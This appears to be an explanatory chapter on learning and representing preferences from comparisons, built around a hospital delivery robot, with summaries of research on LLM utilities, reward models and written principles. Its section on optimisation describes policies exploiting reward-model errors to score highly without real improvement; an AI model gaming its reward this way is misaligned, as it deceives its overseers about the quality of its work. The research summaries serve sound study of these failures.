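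With the new lift, speed in the lobby changes the robot's route. The rules don't compare runs through different places, so they can't settle whether the robot should slow down there, and neither policy dominates the other. Drago and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it, which may leave the robot with a long list of optimal policies and no way to choose among them. They suggest looking for less demanding definitions of dominance, such as requiring a policy to be better under only some of the compatible utilities.

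Bianconi (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, takes the conjectured difficulty as a reason to use rewards with several numbers per step. People can answer that two trajectories are incomparable, and in his models this answer is likely when one trajectory is much better on one number and much worse on another. He proves that no model with all the properties he wants has a *convex* loss, the kind for which standard training can't get stuck at a poor solution. However, in a test on 44,850 pairs of trajectories from a small grid world, ten fits of each of two models ended with losses within 1 per cent of each other. The answers in this test came from simulated experts that followed the same models.

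With several rewards, the robot can run backward induction under different weights and check whether the decision changes. In the earlier reward vector, a slow step on the ward earned 4 for safety, while a fast one earned −8 for safety and 2 for promptness. If the weights add up to 1 and speed doesn't affect the route, slow is better whenever the weight on safety is above one seventh. The robot can therefore choose to go slowly even if a manager can't say whether that weight is 0.4 or 0.7.

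### Does having a utility function predict anything?

People sometimes reason in the opposite direction, from behaviour to preferences. They argue that a highly capable AI system will avoid inconsistent choices, so it will act as if it maximised expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

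The utility function is easy to construct. It depends on the whole history and gives 1 point for each step at which the system takes the action it would in fact take after that history, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the delivery robot has a fault and goes fast, slow, slow, fast, slow regardless of where it is. It earns 5 points out of 5 under this utility, and any other behaviour earns less. If a system could prolong its job by acting differently, the utility must stop awarding points after the first deviation, so that the extra steps can't raise the total.

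Shah also uses this freedom constructively in the discussion of his essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, where he points out that anyone who accepts a ranking of all possible action sequences can find a utility function that makes the best sequence optimal. Such a function therefore exists even if a person's actual choices violate the usual axioms, but finding the ranking is the hard part.

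A utility of this kind saves no space, because it is a copy of the behaviour. Over five steps, the robot can face 4,665 histories when it chooses a speed. There are 2⁴⁶⁶⁵ ways to assign a speed to each history, and each of these policies has a utility that fits it. A stationary reward is far more restrictive. If speed doesn't affect the route, only eight of these policies can be the single best one, because the robot must choose the same speed whenever it is in the same place. Someone who knows that the robot maximises such a reward, and has seen it once in each place, can predict everything else it will do.

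Several critics accept the construction but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the axioms may still discourage behaviour they permit. In the discussion of *coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, one participant agrees that the theorems don't rule out useful tools without goals, but calls it "wildly misleading" to say that utility maximisation can rationalise all behaviour.

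There is good reason to expect many trained systems to care about results, because training doesn't treat all utility functions alike. Suppose the robot keeps using up its battery to go from the street to the lobby, to the ward and back to the street without delivering anything. A utility function over histories can value these round trips for their own sake, but a program trained on completed deliveries would lose the habit. This argument depends on how people train the systems, though, and Shah claims only that the axioms can't establish the conclusion without such additional facts.

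Another reply is to limit what the utility may depend on. If it can depend only on things that people or training processes care about, the exact pattern of the faulty robot's speeds doesn't count as an outcome, and the construction fails. But allowing only the state of the world at a single moment would be too strict. It would rule out ordinary wishes, such as a musician's wish to play a whole piece and not just its last note, or the manager's wish that the robot cross the mat before it enters the ward.

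The manager's stored answers are harder to reinterpret than the robot's behaviour, because the designer decides which outcomes count as the same and can ask the manager about them again. If the answers form a cycle over three fixed runs, no utility function over those runs can fit them all.

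## Testing the representation on choices nobody has compared

Suppose the hospital opens a garden and lets the robot into it. Each step can now take eight forms, so there are 8⁵ = 32,768 trajectories and 536,854,528 pairs. The manager's old full list covers 5.6 per cent of these pairs, and none in which either trajectory enters the garden.

The reward table lacks two values, one for a slow step in the garden and one for a fast step. It still determines how the two runs compare in 16.3 per cent of the pairs, because the missing values cancel when both runs contain the same number of slow garden steps and the same number of fast ones.

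A reward built on features may give a value to every choice, including those in places nobody has compared. Suppose the designer describes places by noise and crowding. The street is noisy but not crowded, the lobby is noisy and crowded, and the ward is quiet and crowded. The designer gives 1 point for going fast, 2 for being somewhere quiet, and a further −6 for doing both. These three numbers reproduce all six entries in the table. The garden is quiet and usually empty. Since crowding earns no points, a slow step there earns 2 and a fast one −3, the same as on the ward.

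But the designer could equally well have used "quiet and crowded" in place of "quiet". The resulting reward agrees with the first on all 30,229,200 old pairs, so no test in the old world can distinguish them. In the garden, the second reward gives 0 for a slow step and 1 for a fast one. If the manager's preferences match the second reward, a robot that follows the first will move slowly through an empty garden. It may even spend the whole job there, since five slow steps in the garden earn 10 under the first reward, as much as the best run on the ward.

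### What can justify an answer

Transitivity implies some answers without any assumption about features. If the manager prefers a new run through the garden to Run A, and Run A to Run B, then the manager prefers the new run to Run B. If the old runs are already completely ranked, 13 answers are enough to place one new run among them, which settles 7,776 pairs. But transitivity implies nothing about a run until the manager has compared it with another. Placing all 24,992 new runs could take 365,856 answers, or three weeks at five seconds each.

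A designer can use shared features to predict people's preferences about a run that nobody has compared with anything. This assumes that the features matter in the same way in the new place and that the description includes every feature that matters.

A neural network may learn its own features, so its predictions also depend on which kinds of function its architecture and training favour. A lookup table with one utility per run has no such tendency and can only give every new run the same default score. After learning from the same comparisons, both may order the old runs perfectly. In the garden, the table then predicts ties, while the network might behave like either of the two feature rewards.

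A forum post describes a small experiment in which a network was trained on comparisons from a short ordered list. The network recovered the order even when a tenth of the answers were random, and it gave similar scores to items whose comparisons formed a cycle. When a reader asked why the experimenter hadn't used a table, which would be easier to train on so few items, the experimenter replied that networks generalise better. That is a good reason to use a network, but recovering the order of a list it was trained on doesn't test generalisation.

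### Answering only when every compatible utility agrees

A designer can use a method that makes no prediction when a person's earlier answers don't settle a choice. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) describe outcomes by yes-or-no attributes and look for the simplest utility functions that fit a person's answers. Their method predicts a preference only if it holds under all of these utility functions.

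Their example has four attributes, a, b, c and d. The person prefers d alone to c alone, c to b, and b to a. One utility function compatible with these preferences gives a, b, c and d the values 1, 2, 3 and 5, and another gives them 1, 3, 4 and 5. Under the first, a and d together are worth 6 and b and c together are worth 5. Under the second, the totals are 6 and 7. Which pair comes out ahead depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, so the method makes no prediction for this comparison. It does predict that the person prefers b and d together to a and c together, because they prefer b to a and d to c.

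A program can use linear programming to check whether one outcome beats another under every compatible utility, without listing the utilities, of which there are usually infinitely many. It finds the compatible utility most favourable to the second outcome. If the second outcome still scores lower, the first beats it under all the other compatible utilities too.

As long as the chosen attributes and interactions can represent all the answers, further comparisons can add predictions but can't reverse any. If a new answer doesn't fit, the designer has to allow more interactions between attributes, which can remove predictions but can't reverse them.

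Gilbert and colleagues tested the cautious method on simulated people. Each person sorted up to 25 of 32 possible outcomes into 12 ordered categories, and the method then predicted preferences between pairs from a random set of ten outcomes. The researchers compared it with a program that picks one compatible utility and with a classifier inspired by Domshlak and Joachims. The cautious method made fewer predictions, but a larger share were correct. Its advantage was greater when the attributes interacted a lot.

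Part of the advantage may come from the scoring. A prediction about two outcomes in the same category could never count as correct, which penalised methods that answer almost every question.

The method also makes stronger assumptions about features than about numbers. It selects the utilities whose interactions involve the fewest attributes, and among those, the ones with the fewest parameters. Suppose the designer describes each of the robot's steps as fast or slow, quiet or noisy, and crowded or uncrowded. The old ranking of the steps requires an interaction between two attributes but not between all three. All of the simplest utilities then rank slow above fast in the garden. The method therefore predicts that the manager wants the robot to go slowly there, which is wrong if the manager objects to speed only in places that are both quiet and crowded.

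If the designer allows a three-way interaction, the compatible utilities rank a fast step and a slow step in the garden differently, so the method makes no prediction. Asking for that one comparison would resolve the difference. Looking for pairs that the compatible utilities rank differently is a good way to choose the next question.

### Models that report their doubt

A *Gaussian process* gives a probability for each choice instead of leaving some unanswered. It treats the unknown utility as a random function. The designer specifies how strongly the utilities of similar outcomes vary together, and the person's answers narrow down the possible functions.

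Suppose the designer expects the reward for a slow step in any place to follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and then learns that the reward on the ward is 2. If the garden's reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the ward's, the estimate for the garden is 1, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If the correlation is 0.9, the estimate is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A fast step in the lobby is worth 1. The probability that a slow step in the garden is worth more than that is 50 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 and 82 per cent with a correlation of 0.9.

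This model at least includes a measure of uncertainty, but the amount of uncertainty depends on the assumed correlation. Comparisons from the street, lobby and ward can't show how similar the garden is to the ward in the ways that matter to the manager.

The usual version of the model assumes every outcome has a single utility. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) drops that assumption, so its model can represent cyclic preferences. The learned preferences can also be used to find clusters of items that are comparable with one another.

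More data can't remove every kind of doubt. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimates a range of utilities for each outcome, to detect when something missing from the data influences the answers. It measures how much of the variation in utility the outcomes themselves explain. If the nurses who split evenly between early, fast runs and late, slow ones feel equally strongly, both kinds of run have the same average utility, so the outcomes explain none of the variation, even if more nurses are asked.

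### What to hold out

The usual way to check a fitted model is to hold back some of the answers and see whether the model predicts them. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) distinguishes predicting answers from recovering the true weights of a utility function. A model can predict every comparison with the wrong weights. In the earlier ward example, values of −3 and −28 for a fast step fitted the same comparisons but implied different choices between lotteries.

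Before testing the model, the designer should repeat some questions to find out how predictable the manager is. Suppose the manager chooses the better run 90 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers to the same question then agree 82 per cent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model can't be expected to predict more than 90 per cent of such answers. If some pairs are harder than others, an agreement rate of 82 per cent implies a lower limit.

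The designer can then run three tests, each harder than the one before:

| What to hold out | What the training data still contain | What success shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Other comparisons of the same outcomes | The answers fit together | Errors about new outcomes |
| Outcomes | Similar outcomes | The model's features carry over to similar outcomes | Features that hardly vary in the data |
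| Kinds of outcome | Only other kinds | The model can handle at least one new setting | Differences that appear only in the next setting |

Holding out pairs is a weak test of generalisation. If the manager's ranking is consistent and the designer holds out a random fifth of the pairs, nearly all the missing answers follow from the rest by transitivity. Suppose five runs rank between the two runs in a held-out pair. Each of the five links the two if the training data include its comparisons with both, and the chance of that is 0.8², or 64 per cent. The chance that none does is 0.36⁵, or 0.6 per cent. A lookup table of utilities can therefore do very well on this test even though it contains no information about the garden.

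The designer holds out outcomes by removing every comparison that involves certain runs. Holding out a tenth of the runs removes 19 per cent of the pairs. When the test compares two held-out runs, a lookup table can do no better than chance. A reward function defined on single steps should do well, because the training runs contain all the same steps in other combinations.

The designer could hold out a kind of outcome by removing every run that enters the ward. That leaves 1,024 runs in the street and the lobby, where going fast is always better. A model trained on these runs is likely to recommend going fast on the ward too. This failure would show, before the garden opens, that the model can't be trusted with a new place. The designer should also leave out the street and the lobby in turn, although three places allow only three such tests.

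### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

The largest claims about fitting utilities to comparisons concern the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on the ones likely to be most informative. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

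They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly. If outcome A has mean utility m_A and variance v_A, and B has m_B and v_B, the model chooses A over B with probability

$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right).
$$

Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a given point. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, A wins 84 per cent of the time. This *Thurstonian* model resembles Bradley–Terry but also lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others.

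The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes in larger models. This lottery comparison is a stronger test than holding out pairs, because it checks whether the utility of one outcome can be predicted from the utilities of others.

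The fitted utilities are less impressive as predictors of behaviour. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such exchange rates, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for N lives in each country and calculated which numbers had equal utility. If two countries have the same a, a tenfold exchange rate means that the utilities of equal numbers of lives differ by only 2.3a. So when a is small, a slight error in the fitted utilities can change the rate greatly.

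In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose each outcome about as often as a simulated citizens' assembly did. On held-out questions, the model matched the assembly's majority vote 90.6 per cent of the time, up from 73.2 per cent before fine-tuning. They describe this as generalising to new scenarios, but the 12,746 questions involved only 373 outcomes. Because they held out a fifth of the questions rather than a fifth of the outcomes, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The result therefore mostly shows that the model could handle new pairs of familiar outcomes. A language model also simulated the citizens, so the test doesn't show agreement with real people.

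Models sometimes chose the same label, A or B, regardless of which outcome it was attached to. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how models express indifference when forced to choose, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. A utility function fits the averaged answers better, which supports their interpretation. But a model that habitually answers "A" to difficult questions would produce the same pattern.

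### Do the fitted utilities describe anything stable?

Later work supports the link between capability and coherence but raises doubts about what the utilities mean. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reproduces the link with new outcomes and a wider range of models. It also studies preferences that models reveal by choosing between real tasks instead of stating them, and cites a study from the same year that found only moderate coherence.

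*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that a model answering with a single token picks it by a rule with exactly the same form as the Luce choice rule. If each option had a fixed utility, adding a third option would leave the odds between the first two unchanged. But the models calculate each option's score from the whole question, and the researchers found that adding a plainly worse option routinely changed the odds. The models were otherwise coherent about the economic content of the choices. Utilities fitted to pairs therefore may not predict choices from longer menus.

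Another way to find weaknesses is to vary one property of an outcome at a time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) starts from 510 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and leaves out 149 that can't sensibly be called better or worse. It arranges variations on the rest in ladders, where each step should be a small improvement, and uses a language model to check whether it is. The ladders test for mistakes that overall accuracy can hide. For example, a utility function may correctly rank a large gain above a disaster but put two similar gains in the wrong order.

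Utilities may also have little influence on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between utilities and behavior, and cites research in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

These questions also matter for storing human preferences, because designers increasingly ask a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's average judgements fit one stable utility in dollars. If Run A is worth 30 dollars more to the manager than Run D, and Run D 20 dollars more than Run E, then Run A should be worth 50 dollars more than Run E. An estimate of 40 dollars would be inconsistent, whatever the manager thinks. The paper concludes that the judgements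 are not self-consistent. Even self-consistent judgements could misrepresent what the person wants.

### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Two reward models can learn equally well from the same comparisons and still generalise differently. An *explicit* reward model adds a component to a language model that computes a score from the language model's internal representation of a response. An *implicit* one, as in direct preference optimisation, scores a response by the change in the probability the language model gives it. In 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues investigated why implicit models often do worse on new text by training both kinds on the same data, from the same starting language models.

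Their explanation is that implicit models depend more on the particular words in a response. Suppose each response is a single word and training raises the reward for "yes" above the reward for "no". In an implicit model, the language model calculates the score for each word from a separate list of numbers. If its internal representation of the question stays fixed, this training changes only the lists for "yes" and "no". The implicit rewards for "certainly" and "never" stay equal, so the model does no better than chance at choosing between them. An explicit model calculates the reward from its representation of the response, so "certainly" gets a score similar to that of "yes" if their representations are similar.

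In the experiments, explicit models did better than implicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit models did about as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. Rewording the held-out responses and changing the subject therefore test different abilities, and a designer should do both.

RewardBench 2, a benchmark published in 2025, tests reward models on new prompts from real users. The model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, whereas the original benchmark used pairs. On average, reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on the original. Some of this drop may come from the change in format, because a model that ranks each pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would score the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73 per cent of the time.

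A reward model's score on the benchmark predicted how well it picked the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, success also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. A designer should therefore test a reward model with the system that will use it.

### When optimisation finds the errors

A reward model that predicts nearly every comparison correctly can still fail when a program searches many responses for the highest score. Suppose the model greatly overrates one response in 10,000. A test with 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 responses, so it has about a one in three chance of including an overrated one, and one such response would barely lower the measured accuracy. A program that generates 10,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the model overrates.

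Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They had one large reward model label comparisons in place of people, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model's responses against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's fell.

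They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting language model. When the program picked the best of n responses, the true score was close to

$$
R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),
$$

where α measures the initial benefit and β how quickly errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At d = 5 the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, β log d took the place of βd. Larger reward models and more data generally delayed the decline.

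Training directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and similar methods, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the training data.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps only if very large errors in the reward are rare enough. Suppose the starting model writes a certain text once in a billion times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that produces this text 1 per cent of the time diverges from the starting model by only about 0.15, but its average reward is 10 points higher. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that when errors have a heavy tail like this, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with a tiny divergence and no real improvement. When large errors are rarer and are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty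 improves the true result. The reward models they examined seemed to fall into this safer group, though tests of this kind can easily miss rare errors.

Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward is useful for training. In 2025, another team led by Razin proved that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a language model currently writes, training will be very slow, even if the scores are in exactly the right order. A less accurate reward with larger differences between scores can produce better results in the same time. A designer should therefore repeat the comparisons during training, using the responses or runs that the program has learned to produce. For the robot, the designer would show the manager the runs with the highest rewards. With the reward based on "quiet", 32 runs tie for first place with a reward of 10. If the reward based on "quiet and crowded" matches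 the manager's preferences, the true values of those runs range from 0 to 10.

### Compressing comparisons into written principles

A designer can also store preferences as short instructions that people can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method that Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a few written principles that explain a set of comparisons. It reverses constitutional AI, which uses written principles to produce feedback for training.

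A language model first suggests principles that might explain why someone preferred one response to the other in each pair. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then checks how each remaining principle would decide the comparisons, and the program keeps the principles that agree with the most original choices. To test these principles, a language model tries to reproduce the original choices given only the principles and the pairs.

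The score means little unless the designer also tests the language model without the principles. The model may already favor accurate and polite answers, so it could reproduce many comparisons without any instructions. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested it with people's answers reversed, so that its usual choices were wrong. The principles were especially helpful on these reversed comparisons.

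The principles "Go slowly near patients" and "Otherwise go fast" might be enough to reproduce the manager's answers about the robot's speed. They take up less than 50 bytes, but only because the language model that interprets them already contains the concept of a patient. They also don't specify how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, so they can't determine every choice between runs.

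"Go slowly in quiet places" would reproduce the same answers, so a high score doesn't prove that a principle was the manager's reason. But the manager can read both versions and say which one is right before the robot enters the garden, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

### When the concepts stop applying

Even a principle that the manager approves can become unclear in a new situation, a problem Armstrong calls *model splintering*. People and AI systems describe the world with concepts that rely on several features occurring together, and in a new situation some of those features can occur without the others.

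On the ward, a patient is someone who is on the hospital's list, lies in a bed and could easily be hurt, so the robot gets the same answers whichever of these features it uses to recognise patients. In the garden, a patient in a coat may be walking quickly towards the gate, while a frail visitor with no hospital record sits on a bench. "Go slowly near patients" now has several possible meanings, and every old comparison fits all of them.

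Testing on more held-out examples from the old data can't show which meaning the manager intended, because the features always occurred together there. Giving the robot a more precise utility over outcomes described in the old terms doesn't help either. Armstrong wants an AI system to notice when its concepts are splintering and to extend them carefully or ask for guidance. In the garden, the robot could slow down for both people until the manager decides whether the rule was meant to protect those on the hospital's list or anyone who might be hurt.
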